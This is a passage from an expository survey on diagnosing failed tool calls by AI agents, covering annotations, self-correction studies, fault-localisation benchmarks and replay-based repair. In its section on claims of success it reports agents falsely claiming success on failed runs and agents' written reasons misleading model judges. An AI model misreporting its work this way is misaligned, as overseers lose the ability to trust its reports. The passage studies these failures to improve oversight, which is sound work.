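Suppose the agent in run B wrote "I need the current policy" before it requested the outdated one. The log then shows that the call contradicted the stated goal. The most likely explanation is a wrong argument in the call, but the log doesn't prove this, because the agent may have written a standard phrase that had no bearing on its choice. Lin and colleagues describe a similar limit of their evidence ledger, which records the observable support for an action but not what the agent internally relied on. The shop can test the wrong-argument explanation, for example by rewriting the description of the version argument and checking whether the error becomes rarer.

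The absence of a warning in the recorded reason is even weaker evidence. Anthropic advises developers to read the raw calls and results alongside the agent's reasoning, because what an agent omits can matter more than what it includes.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that what an agent writes can mislead model judges even when its actions stay the same, so code should check any factual claim in a reason against the log. If the agent writes that it is refunding 20 "under the current policy", the harness can look for an earlier `get_policy(current)` call and an amount of 20 in that call's result. In run B it would find neither, and it could hold the payment.

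## Reviews written after a tool call

Once a tool call has run, the agent has something it lacked when it wrote its reason: the result. A *review-after annotation* is text in which the agent assesses that result, or the whole run once it has ended. There are three main kinds:

- A *result check* compares one result with what the agent expected.
- An *error diagnosis* follows a failed call and explains why it failed and what to change.
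- A *run verdict* is the agent's judgement of whether it completed the task, often in its closing message.

An error message prompts the agent to write a diagnosis, but the agent writes a result check only if it or its harness looks for a discrepancy. A run verdict is the least certain of the three, because it judges a final state that the agent may never have read.

### A four-part record

A short four-part record works for both result checks and error diagnoses. The table shows one for the rejected refund in run A and one for the policy lookup in run B, where no error occurred.

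| Part | Run A, after `issue_refund(40)` | Run B, after `get_policy(outdated)` |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | The refund of 40 goes through | A policy marked as current, with one amount for late deliveries |
| Observed | Error: amount above the limit | "Late delivery: refund 20" |
| Discrepancy | No refund, and no source for the amount of 40 | Nothing shows that this policy is current |
| Next action | Read the current policy | Request the current policy |

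The expected result in a review should come from the reason the agent recorded before the call, because an agent that writes it afterwards can fit it to what happened. The harness can copy the observed result from its log. The agent then only has to write the discrepancy between the two and the next action.

In run A, an agent could clear the error by trying smaller amounts until the tool accepted one. But a refund of 30 would be accepted and would overpay the customer by 4. The more useful diagnosis is that the agent had never looked up the amount.

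An agent that reviews only its errors would write nothing in run B. Even if it reviewed every call, the result would match a vaguer expectation such as "the refund for late deliveries". The next review would not help either, because the agent expects to refund 20 and the tool confirms a refund of 20. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) includes a rubric for whether the agent distinguishes between "the tool returned X" and "X is confirmed to be true". In run B, the agent had no confirmation that the 20 returned by the tool was the current amount.

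### Reflection since 2023

A review can change what an agent does because the harness adds it to the context, which the model reads before making the next call. Reflexion, a method from 2023, stored feedback on one attempt for use in the next. Self-Refine, from the same year, had one model answer a question, criticise its own answer and revise it. According to *Failure makes the agent stronger* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), later studies found that a model working alone often misses subtle errors.

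Newer results are mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) compares self-correction methods on common-sense questions, mathematics and programming. It finds that the methods can raise accuracy, especially on complex reasoning, but that reasoning models gain little from them and take much longer. These models may gain little because they already check their work before answering.

### Training a model to repair failed calls

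Su and colleagues treat error diagnosis as a skill a model can learn. They started with conversations that contained correct tool calls and introduced an error into each by putting calls in the wrong order, repeating a call, leaving out a necessary one or corrupting the arguments. A language model then wrote the error message that the tool might have returned.

Next, a model received the correct and broken versions together and drafted a short reflection on what had gone wrong. Two people edited these drafts over 18 days. The resulting set of about 5,000 training examples pairs each wrong call with a reflection and the corrected call, taken directly from the original conversation. About 1,000 test cases stop at the error message, and the model being tested has to supply the rest.

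The trained model responds in a fixed sequence of reflection, call and final answer. In one test case, a user wants quick breakfast recipes with matching smoothies. Before training, the model called the tool that matches recipes with smoothies without giving it either. After training, the model wrote that the inputs were missing, fetched the recipes and the smoothie ingredients, and then called the matching tool.

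Su and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several responses to each example and learns from their rewards. The main reward is

R = S · F, with S = (w_r s_r + w_c s_c + w_f s_f) / (w_r + w_c + w_f).

Here s_r and s_f measure how close the reflection and the final answer are in meaning to the reference. The call score s_c is 1 if every tool name and argument matches the reference, in any order, and 0 otherwise. The weights w set the importance of each part, and the formula omits any part that the reference lacks. The factor F, between 0 and 1, lowers the reward for missing parts, extra parts and the wrong number of calls. If R is very low, the model instead gets some credit for how similar its text is overall to the reference, so it can still learn from near misses.

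A good reflection can raise the score even when the call that follows it is wrong. For example, with equal weights and no final answer in the reference, a reflection that scores 0.9 followed by a single wrong call would give S = 0.45.

The table shows results on the multi-turn tasks of the tool-calling benchmark BFCL and on the repair test. Repair@k is the share of test cases that the model repairs in at least one of k attempts.

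| Model | BFCL multi-turn | Repair@1 | Repair@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.12% → 7.12% | 0.7% → 4.7% | 6.8% → 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.00% → 14.88% | 2.4% → 9.3% | 8.0% → 11.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.25% → 20.75% | 9.6% → 14.9% | 10.6% → 19.5% |

Training mattered more than the instruction to reflect. When Su and colleagues only asked Llama to reflect, its Repair@5 rose from 6.8% to 12.6%. Training it to imitate the examples raised it to 16.9%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 26.4%. But all these versions include a reflection, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from reflecting and how much from practice on corrected calls.

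The models are small, and even after training they repaired fewer than 15% of failures on the first attempt. The researchers note that larger models may have less room to improve. The training examples also limit what the models can learn, because every broken call comes with an error message. Run A resembles the examples in which the right repair is to go back and make a missing call. But none of the examples trains a model to question a result that looks normal, as the agent in run B needed to do.

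### What a review can add

When an agent reviews a decision with nothing new in its context, the model produces the review from that context and some random sampling, so the review can't contain facts about the world that the context lacked. To add such facts, the agent needs a new source, such as a tool result, a test or a reader who knows something the agent doesn't.

Despite this argument, unaided reviews can be useful, because a model may not have used all the information it had. In run B, for example, the agent's own call contained the word "outdated", so rereading it could have exposed the error without any new facts. The practical value of unaided reviews depends on how often models find such errors by themselves.

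*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) describes tests in which researchers planted errors in models' reasoning. All the models corrected some of these errors without outside help, but all except DeepSeek's R1 became noticeably less accurate.

Models are also worse at correcting errors in their own text than errors in text from elsewhere. In one test in *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy was 82% when the error came from outside and 69% when it was in the model's own output. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) changed only the label that marked a wrong claim as the model's own thought. When the claim was labelled as outside text, models explicitly corrected it 23 to 93 percentage points more often, and the effect was statistically significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject.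 The new label added no facts about the problem, so part of the weakness lies in how models treat their own text. A developer could try presenting an agent's earlier steps to it as an outside record, although the effect was found on mathematics and logic questions and may not carry over to tool calls.

Feedback from the environment can help further. In *As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, 2026), agents planned up to five actions at once and wrote down the expected outcomes of, on average, fewer than half of them. After each action with a written expectation, software compared the expected outcome with the actual one. If they didn't match, the software discarded the remaining actions and the agent made a new plan. In one example, the agent expected a robot to pick up a pear that wasn't there. Without the check, the agent sent the robot on to the sofa empty-handed.

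A simpler version replanned only when the environment reported a failure. The agent that checked expectations scored 3.73 points higher than this version on ALFWorld's household tasks and 5.21 points higher on ScienceWorld, a benchmark of simulated science experiments. Only one model was tested on each benchmark. The checks seem to have caught problems that error messages missed. They used more tokens than the simpler version, but 41% and 30% fewer on the two benchmarks than an agent that called the model before every action, which scored about the same.

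In another interactive environment, adding a self-reflection module raised task success from 24.0% to 41.3%, according to *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents* (2026). Success on medium-length tasks, however, stayed at 11.9%.

Agents also recover from errors in ordinary use. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, found 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of web and computer-use agents. The agents recovered from 725 of these errors without help, and in 553 of those recoveries they visibly recognised the error first. One agent, searching for flights, selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" there. It noticed the mistake on the next step and soon returned to the search. In the other 172 recoveries, the agent didn't visibly recognise the error, so a log without a written review doesn't show that an error persisted. The data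 also don't show that recognising an error caused the recovery. The three models on computer-use tasks recovered from between 46% and 66% of their errors, and the one model on web tasks recovered from 33%.

### Claims of success on failed runs

Just over a third of the failed τ²-bench runs in Advani's data ended with a false claim of success, but the share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model. In these runs, Qwen tended to reason that the requested action should have worked, without checking the database. Advani also examined 1,879 failed AppWorld runs in which the agent recorded its own status, and the agent had recorded success in 1,425 of them (75.8%). Those agents used older models such as GPT-4o, and Advani excluded two agent designs that always record success.

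Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, ran 519 tasks on normal and deliberately altered websites. On the altered sites, each of six agents had failed in between 54% and 85% of the runs it declared finished. Declaring a run finished is a slightly weaker signal than claiming success, because an agent can also stop and report a problem.

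One type of alteration made the website return a success message without saving anything, and the agents failed 70% of the 504 runs with this alteration. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received such a message and finished without checking the order. The run would have passed a review of the message alone. Yin and colleagues suggest that agents should reread the relevant data before finishing.

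Agents sometimes claim success too early. *VIGIL* (Cruz, 2025) describes a separate program that reads an agent's logs and proposes repairs. The program found that a reminder agent announced success before the reminder service had confirmed anything, with an average delay of 97 seconds. This was a single case with 12 logged events from an agent built for the test, so it illustrates the fault but gives little evidence of how common it is.

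An agent's claims of success are more reliable when it succeeds more often. In Advani's τ²-bench data, 82% of runs succeeded. If all the successful runs ended with a claim of success, about 7% of such claims would be false. On harder tasks, claims would be much less reliable if the agent still claimed success after the same share of failed runs.

A numerical score from the agent's own model has similar problems. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked models to estimate the probability that a fix for a programming task was correct. The reviewer, a fresh copy of the model that wrote the fix, could read the code but not run tests. The table compares a standard review with an estimate made before any work began and with a review in which the model was told to look for bugs.

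| Model | Actual success | Predicted in standard review | AUROC before work | AUROC, standard review | AUROC, bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

In standard reviews, a fresh reader with no test to run separated good fixes from bad ones little better than guessing. Estimates made before any work ranked the tasks slightly better than these reviews did for all three models, although the differences could be due to chance.

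The bug search reduced overconfidence. For GPT, it lowered the scores of good and bad fixes almost equally. For Gemini and Claude, it lowered the scores of bad fixes more, but with 100 tasks this difference could be due to chance. In one case, the standard reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer found that another function would drop the new field and gave the fix a 25% chance, and the fix failed. The evidence was already in the code, so the second reviewer did better because it searched more thoroughly. The bug search cost $0.52 per fix, compared with $0.23 for the standard review.

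The accuracy of an agent's report also depends on the situation in which it reports. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) describes tests in which researchers withdrew a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the task was no more complete than before.

A fixed report format may reduce false claims of success after a tool fails. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed. With ordinary instructions, 22.8% of responses falsely claimed success. An instruction to be open about failures reduced this to 9.3%, and a report with separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action reduced it to 0.8%. The share of useful responses rose from 74.9% to 98.8%.

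The tool failed in every task, so that test favours caution and can't show whether the format would also make agents deny real successes. The errors were concentrated in requests that forced a choice or asked the model to hide the failure, so the rate may be lower in ordinary use. The format also can't supply missing evidence. In run B, the agent could truthfully list the policy text and the refund confirmation as evidence and still report success.

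### Using reasons and reviews together to find a fault

A reason and a review form a pair when the reason includes an expected result and the review compares it with the actual one. If every call has such a pair, the first step where they disagree is a candidate for the fault:

t* = the smallest t for which the result of call t doesn't meet the expectation written before it.

A reader can start at t* instead of reading the whole log, but may have to work backwards from there. In run A, t* is the third call, where the agent expected the refund to go through. The cause lies earlier, because the agent should already have read the policy, but that omission can't be t* because a call that never happened has no pair. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) includes a prompt with a similar allowance, under which a reviewer flags an earlier step if a later observation shows that it was wrong.

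In run B, the first disagreement occurs at the second call, but only if the agent wrote that it expected a policy marked as current. With the vaguer expectation, every pair agrees. Agreement means only that events matched the agent's beliefs, which can be wrong. Zhu, Che and colleagues likewise note that a matching outcome doesn't show that the agent's strategy is right.

The system built by Zhu, Che and colleagues also skips the check for actions that gather information, since an agent can't predict what it will find. In run B, that rule would skip `get_policy`, the call with the error. The agent can't predict the amount, but it can predict that the result should be a current policy, so the shop should ask the agent to state expectations of that kind. For text, the system measures whether the expectation and the observation are similar in meaning, so amounts would need a separate, exact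 check.

False alarms are another difficulty. In their experiments, about 33% of the checked outcomes didn't match the expectation in text environments, and about 71% didn't in environments where the agent received images. If mismatches were independent, a 33% rate would give a run with ten checked actions a 98% chance of at least one mismatch. Expectations written several actions ahead are probably wrong more often than those written just before a call. Still, many first mismatches will be harmless, and the first one that the agent never resolved may be a better candidate.

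No published study appears to have tested whether such pairs help people or software find the faulty step in a log. Zhu, Che and colleagues tested them as a signal to replan during a run. Bi and colleagues' action-mismatch test compares a call with the purpose stated before it, but does not use a prediction of the result. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) describes a model judge that compares the outcome of several actions with their intended goal to decide whether to continue.

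*When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports a user study in which participants checked an agent's work much as a person would use the pairs. When a result looked wrong, they typically went through the steps from the beginning and compared the agent's descriptions with screenshots. In three trials with a cooking game, participants noticed the bad result but missed the first error because they had expected the agent to correct it later. A direct test would give reviewers the same failed runs with and without the pairs and measure how often they found the faulty step. It would also need runs by an agent that wrote no annotations, since writing an expectation can change the call that follows.

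## Finding the step where a run failed

A researcher has to decide which step in a log is faulty before testing whether a reviewer can find it. In run B, the agent read the outdated policy, refunded 20 instead of 26 and emailed the customer the wrong amount. Any of those three calls could be the faulty step, depending on the definition.

### Four meanings of "the failing step"

| Meaning | Definition | In run B |
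|---|---|---|
| First mistake | The earliest step at which the agent does something wrong | Call 2, `get_policy(outdated)` |
| Point of no return | The step after which the agent can no longer reach the goal | Call 3, `issue_refund(20)` |
| Visible symptom | The earliest step at which an observer can tell that something is wrong | Call 4, `send_email(20)`, for the customer |
| Correctable step | The earliest step at which one corrected action would make the run succeed | Call 2, `get_policy(outdated)` |

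The point of no return is call 3 if the tools allow only one refund per order. If the agent could pay the missing 6 afterwards, the goal would stay reachable until the run ended.

Where the error first becomes visible depends on who is looking. The customer first sees the wrong amount in the email, but a reader of the log who knows that the current refund is 26 can spot the error at call 3. A program that searches for error messages will not find it.

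In run B, the first mistake is also the correctable step, but the two can differ. Suppose the agent had first mistyped the order number, received an error and then looked up O-17. The typing error would be the first mistake, but correcting it would not change the refund. Bi and colleagues, whose diagnostic program is AgentScope, criticise a well-known benchmark because its labels typically mark the first mistake, which a capable agent may repair later.

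Researchers often call the correctable step the *decisive step*. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the earliest step at which correcting a single action would reverse the failure. *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) gives a formal version. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. The decisive step of a failed run is the earliest step ηₜ for which some replacement, with all earlier steps unchanged, leads to a run with Z = 0.

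Taken literally, this definition doesn't require ηₜ to be wrong. If the agent in run B had opened with `get_policy(current)` instead of `get_order(O-17)`, it might have gone on to pay 26. Call 1 would then be the decisive step, even though it wasn't an error. People who label runs avoid this by considering only steps that contain an error.

Other researchers define the decisive step differently. For Naagarajan and Streif, it is the point of no return. AgentScope picks the failure that best explains the bad outcome, which may not be the first. Two methods could therefore pick different steps in run B and both be right by their own definitions.

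### Runs in which the agent simply stops

Suppose the agent looks up order O-17, reads the current policy and then hands the customer to a human without issuing the refund. This is an *omission*. The run has no point of no return, because the agent could still have issued the refund when it stopped, so the only thing to correct is the decision to stop.

Naagarajan and Streif describe an airline run of this kind. The agent reasoned, looked up the customer's details, reasoned again and transferred the customer to a human, without making the requested change to the reservation. They still label such runs, using the point where the agent gave up, which is the hand-off or, if there was none, the last step that used a tool. This puts the label at or near the end of the run, which matters a great deal when they test methods for finding the labelled step.

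### Where step labels come from

People are the simplest source of labels for the step where a run failed. Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, has 184 failed runs by teams of agents, with one labelled step per run. Teams designed by an algorithm produced 126 of the runs, which average about 9 steps. The other 58 come from a hand-designed team and average about 52 steps.

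Wang and colleagues built a similar benchmark, RootSE, from the runs of programming agents. They started with 500 runs and removed those with ambiguous tasks, unfair tests or more than one failing test, which left 102. Two people labelled each run independently, with a Cohen's κ of 0.78, and then settled their disagreements with a third person's help. For 30 of the runs, they also replaced the labelled step with a corrected one and let the agent continue, and all 30 succeeded. This is good evidence that correcting the labelled step works, but an earlier correction might have worked too.

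The filtering probably makes RootSE easier than ordinary logs, because many failed runs have no single cause. In TRAIL, another benchmark with human labels, 81% of 143 runs contain more than one labelled error, and the average is about four.

Researchers can also plant the fault. To build their benchmark AgentErrata, Bi and colleagues took successful runs, inserted a fault and kept the runs that then failed. The faulty step is therefore known, but a planted fault may be easier to recognise than a natural one. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to compare the wording of the steps in a run and pick the faulty one. It found the exact step in 90.9% of runs with planted faults, but in only 27.1% and 37.5% in two sets of natural failures.

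Training data may explain part of that gap, since there were 6,257 runs with planted faults and only 218 and 126 with natural ones. But the classifier still found 86.8% of the planted faults with the content words masked, so it may have learned to recognise traces that the planting leaves in the text. A high score on planted faults is weak evidence that a method will work on an organisation's own logs.

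Naagarajan and Streif obtain labels by replay. For each task, τ-bench supplies a list of actions that leads to the correct final database. After each step of a failed run, their software checks whether those actions could still produce that database. The point of no return is the first database change after which they can't. This method requires no human judgement, but it tests only the listed actions, not other possible repairs. In run B, a further `issue_refund(26)` after the refund of 20 would bring the total to 46. Replay would therefore label call 3 as the point of no return, even if a further refund of 6 could have fixed the problem.

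### How the main methods work

The simplest methods use a language model as a judge to find the decisive step. In *all-at-once* judging, the judge receives the whole run and names a step. In *step-by-step* judging, it receives the first step, then the first two, and so on, and stops when it identifies the latest step as the decisive one. In *binary search*, the judge decides which half of the run contains the error, then repeats this on that half until one step remains.

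Each method's weakness comes from what the judge reads. An all-at-once judge has to keep track of a long text in which the error may be a single word. A step-by-step judge would have to recognise the wrong policy in run B before any money had moved. The judge also only estimates whether a corrected step would have made the run succeed, since, as Xia and colleagues point out, it never carries out the correction.

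AgentScope uses software and a language model to convert the log into a graph before it looks for errors. Each node is a step, with fields for its purpose, action and result, and the edges show which steps depend on which. The program then runs a separate check for each of its ten failure types. It keeps every suspected failure, with the evidence, until a last stage selects one, so a reader can also see the ones it rejected. This requires many model calls. Analysing a run of 120 steps took 242 calls and about 12 minutes.

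Other methods use a model's internal signals. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, introduce a method called SOAP. An open-weight model, which doesn't have to be the one that ran the agent, reads the log, and the software averages its activations over the text of each step. This gives one list of numbers per step. From a collection of failed runs without step labels, SOAP computes the main directions in which these lists vary and selects a range of them. Faulty steps tend to have small components along the selected directions, so the score is

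S(t) = 1 / (q(t) + ε),

where q(t) is the average squared component of step t along those directions and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

A step can also score high because it inherited an earlier error. After a wrong click, for example, an agent may spend many steps trying to get back, and those steps can look worse than the click. SOAP uses the model's attention, a measure of how much it draws on earlier text, to pass suspicion back to the source. If w(i, t) is the share of step t's attention to earlier steps that goes to step i, then

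final score(i) = S(i) + γ · B(i), with B(i) = Σ w(i, t) S(t) / Σ w(i, t),

where the sums run over all later steps t and γ sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose the four calls of run B have base scores of 1, 4, 5 and 2, so the refund looks most suspicious. The refund draws on the policy lookup with a weight of 0.9. The email draws on the policy lookup with a weight of 0.3 and on the refund with a weight of 0.6. With γ = 0.6, B for the policy lookup is (0.9 × 5 + 0.3 × 2)/1.2 = 4.25, and its final score is 4 + 0.6 × 4.25 = 6.55. The refund's final score is 5 + 0.6 × 2 = 6.2, so SOAP would pick the policy lookup, which is the first mistake.

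### Accuracy on Who&When

When Who&When appeared in 2025, the best methods found the exact step in about 25% of the short, algorithm-generated runs and 9% of the long, hand-designed ones. Scores have risen since, but figures from different papers are hard to compare. CHIEF, a method in which a judge builds a graph of causes, has a published accuracy of 29.3% on the long runs, but it scored 14.9% when Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues reran it with GPT-4o on half of them.

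The fairest comparison is therefore between methods that the same team tested on the same runs. The table shows results from Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, averaged over three random test halves. ErrorProbe, the strongest competing method, uses one model to propose a diagnosis and another to verify it.

| Method | Model | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | GPT-4o | 14.8% | 6.9% |
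| Step-by-step | GPT-4o | 20.6% | 13.8% |
| ErrorProbe | Qwen3.5-9B | 39.7% | 21.8% |
| SOAP | Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6% | 34.5% |

SOAP has an advantage over methods that only prompt a judge, because the researchers chose its settings using labelled steps from a fifth of the runs. A simple classifier trained on those same labels scored 43.9% on the short runs and 20.7% on the long ones, so the labels alone were very useful on short runs. Passing suspicion back to earlier steps raised SOAP's accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6% on the short runs, but added only one correct answer in 87 on the long runs. The samples are small, with 63 short and 29 long runs in each test half.

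SOAP is more useful if someone reads several of its highest-scoring steps. On the short runs, the labelled step was among the top three 74.6% of the time.

AgentScope found the exact step in 25% to 38% of the short runs and 22% to 26% of the long ones, depending on the model and on whether it had the correct answer to the task. Its headline figure of 77.8% includes predictions up to three steps from the label. The short runs have at most ten steps, and that window can cover seven. By the same measure, all-at-once judging with GPT-5.1 reached 79.4%.

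Some of AgentScope's errors may be disagreements about which step counts as the first mistake. When Bi and colleagues inspected its answers with GPT-5.1, many identified a step that came after the labelled first mistake in the same chain of events, such as the step where the agent submitted its answer.

### Why early mistakes are hard to find

TrajAudit, the method that Wang and colleagues tested on RootSE, is designed for long runs by programming agents. Tool results make up about 75% of the text in these runs, and most of them are unrelated to the failure. TrajAudit hides every result that contains neither a code change nor a word such as "exception" or "fail". It also has a model read the failed test and suggest which phase of the work went wrong. An investigating agent then reads the shortened log and can reopen any hidden result. On average, the method hid the results of 95% of the steps,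 and the agent reopened about a fifth of those.

TrajAudit, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and no reference solution, found the exact step where the run failed in 52.0% of the 102 runs. Five other methods using the same model scored between 11.8% and 30.4%. TrajAudit's accuracy fell to 34.3% without the suggestion from the failed test, and to 38.2% when nothing was hidden.

Accuracy depended heavily on where the error was. When the labelled step was in the first fifth of the run, accuracy was 19% to 26%, depending on the model. When it was near the middle, accuracy was 54% to 57%. Of the wrong answers, 81% named a step after the labelled one, by 14.5 steps on average.

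Wang and colleagues found two recurring reasons. Some agents adopted a flawed plan before they changed any code, and TrajAudit named the later step where the plan first had an observable result. In other runs, the error was in the code from early on, but its effects built up slowly. For example, an agent that misreads a bug report as a feature request may then act consistently with that misreading, so the log contains no point where the work goes wrong after a good start. The equivalent error in run B would be to blame the refund instead of the policy lookup.

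If TrajAudit names the labelled step in 52% of runs, and 81% of its errors name a later step, then the labelled step is at or before the named one in about 91% of runs. A reader who starts at the named step and works backwards will therefore usually reach the labelled step, though it may be a dozen or more steps away.

### Rules that never read the run

A method can also score well without understanding anything, if the labels tend to fall in the same place. Naagarajan and Streif tested this with three rules that ignore the content of a run and always choose its first, middle or last step. They define *positional lift* as

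L = Acc(f) − A_pos,

where Acc(f) is the accuracy of method f and A_pos is the accuracy of the best of the three rules on the same runs. To avoid choosing the rule that happens to suit the test data, they also select it on one half of the runs and score it on the other.

The activation signal that had worked fairly well for detecting failed runs was poor at locating the step where a run failed. On all three sets of τ-bench failures, it was right less often than always choosing the last step, so its lift was negative. The signal was right 31% of the time on airline tasks with Llama-3.1 70B, compared with 67% for the last step. With Llama-3.1 8B, it was right 53% of the time on airline tasks, compared with 88%, and 12% of the time on retail tasks, compared with 96%.

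The last-step rule does well because most of these failures are omissions, which the labeling convention places at the end of the run. Among the 596 failures from the detection tests, a separate and larger set, only 66 (11.1%) had a point of no return that replay could verify (36.4% for airline tasks and 2.3% for retail). When Naagarajan and Streif scored the rules only on runs with a verified step, the best rule was right 44.2% of the time, compared with 42.5% for random guessing. The last-step rule's advantage had essentially disappeared, though this test had only 38 runs, many of them short.

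The labels also explain much of the poor performance of model judges on these runs. GPT-4o named one of the first two steps in 18 of the 32 airline runs in which the larger Llama model took at least six steps. It was looking for an early cause, while the labels marked the point where the agent gave up. When the researchers explained this convention to another judge, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another, but it still did worse than the last-step rule on both. TrajAudit's wrong answers are mostly too late and GPT-4o's were mostly too early, which shows how much such results depend on which step the labels are meant to mark.

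Omissions are not always so common. In replays of GPT-4.1's runs on τ²-bench, 63.3% of retail failures and 87.4% of telecom failures had a point of no return. The share also depends on how a point of no return is defined. For a programming agent on SWE-bench Verified, it was 7.6% when the reference repair, added to the agent's work, had to fail the tests, and 52.4% when it was enough that the repair could no longer be applied to the changed files.

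Several published methods keep a clear advantage on Who&When, where people made the labels. Always choosing the first step is right in 15.9% of its short runs, and always choosing the last step is right in 12.1% of its long ones. Besides CHIEF, Naagarajan and Streif examined RAFFLES, in which other models repeatedly check a judge's answer; AgenTracer, a model trained on labelled failures; and CORRECT, which retrieves descriptions of similar past errors. The table gives each method's published accuracy, with its lift in percentage points in brackets.

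| Published result | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best method in the original Who&When paper | 25.4% (+9.5) | 8.6% (−3.4) |
| AgenTracer-8B | 37.3% (+21.4) | 20.7% (+8.6) |
| CORRECT | 38.1% (+22.2) | 17.2% (+5.1) |
| RAFFLES | 51.6% (+35.7) | 27.6% (+15.5) |
| CHIEF | not listed | 29.3% (+17.2) |

On the short runs, AgenTracer, CORRECT and RAFFLES have a lift whose 95% interval excludes zero. On the long runs, only RAFFLES and CHIEF do. The intervals for the original paper's best results include zero on both sets. None of the methods that Naagarajan and Streif ran themselves on agent logs showed a gain that remained significant after they corrected for testing many methods at once. Judges did show such a gain on mathematics problems, where the labelled step has no usual position.

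A stricter comparison lets the baseline use any fixed step number. Always choosing the second step is right in 26.0% of the short Who&When runs, slightly more often than the best method in the original paper. AgenTracer, CORRECT and RAFFLES still score well above 26.0%, although Naagarajan and Streif did not repeat their significance tests against this baseline. SOAP also scores far higher, at 47.6%, but on a different selection of the same runs.

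A classifier that beats a simple rule on runs from familiar agents may not beat it on runs from a new one. Duan and colleagues tested their classifier on agent systems absent from its training data. Across all runs with planted faults, it was right 49.0% of the time, compared with 49.4% for the last-step rule. When each agent system counted equally, the classifier scored 55.0% and the rule 29.1%, so the result depends on which systems supply most of the runs.

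A method with negative lift may still be interpreting the run's content correctly but selecting a different kind of step from the one labeled. A team that wants to try such a tool should therefore decide which kind of step it needs and label those steps in a sample of its own failed runs. It can then exclude the omissions and check whether the tool beats always choosing the first, middle or last step.

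## Testing a diagnosis by replaying the run

A label on a step records an opinion about where a run went wrong, and replaying the run tests that opinion. In run B, the suspected error is the second call, `get_policy(outdated)`. The shop can restore the database and the agent's context to their state just before that call, replace it with `get_policy(current)` and let the same agent continue. If the customer then gets 26 and an email that says so, the correction worked. The agent's later choices vary, so the shop has to repeat the test several times. It also has to find out how often the agent would have succeeded without the correction.

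### Causal repair

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, turn this test into a score for models that diagnose failed runs. A diagnosis consists of a step t and a replacement action a′. Software restores the state before step t, carries out a′ and lets the agent finish the run k times. It then does the same with aₜ, the agent's original action. With Y = 1 for a success and 0 for a failure,

causal repair(t, a′) = (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, aₜ),

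where each sum runs over k = 5 continuations. The subtracted part is called the *placebo*, and the score is in percentage points.

Suppose the agent in run B succeeds in all five continuations after `get_policy(current)`. After repeating `get_policy(outdated)`, it succeeds in one of five, where it notices the mistake and looks up the current policy. The causal repair is 100 − 20 = +80 percentage points.

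Without the placebo, a diagnosis would get credit for recoveries the agent makes by itself. When Canale and Soulis picked steps at random and repeated the agent's own action there, the agent succeeded in 27.7% of continuations, so a diagnosing model that changed nothing would have scored 27.7. With the placebo subtracted, random-step replay scored −0.6, which is zero apart from sampling noise.

The placebo can also change a model's rank. After corrections by DeepSeek V4 Pro, the agent succeeded 53.2% of the time, the fourth-highest rate among 13 models. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked ninth in causal repair because it more often chose steps from which the agent would have recovered anyway.

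### Thirteen models and 62 failures

The runs come from OpsWorld, a simulated back office of an online retailer with 15 tools. One of its three kinds of task is similar to the refund task. A customer asks for compensation for late deliveries, and the agent has to find the current policy among outdated ones and deduct earlier refunds. The other two involve product recalls and damaged stock. At the hardest level, some of the information is in images, such as QR codes and handwritten forms. Code checks the final state, and refunds must be correct to the cent.

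To avoid failures that were just bad luck, Canale and Soulis kept a failed run only if the agent failed the task in at least two of three attempts. They then restored each run to its first irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, and repeated that action five times. They dropped runs in which the agent recovered more than once. The remaining 62 failures averaged 66 steps and had a recovery rate of 3.5% in that test. The recovery rate from random steps was much higher, partly because the selection had removed runs that recovered from the tested step.

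Each diagnosing model received the task, the agent's instructions, the list of tools and the whole run. It was told that the run had failed, but not why, and had to name one step and one action to replace it. The software discarded or shortened free text in that action, such as the reason for a refund, so the model could not use it to give the agent instructions.

Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair, +51.3 points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, +32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the order is not a reliable ranking. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Haiku gained 15.2 points when Canale and Soulis raised its setting.

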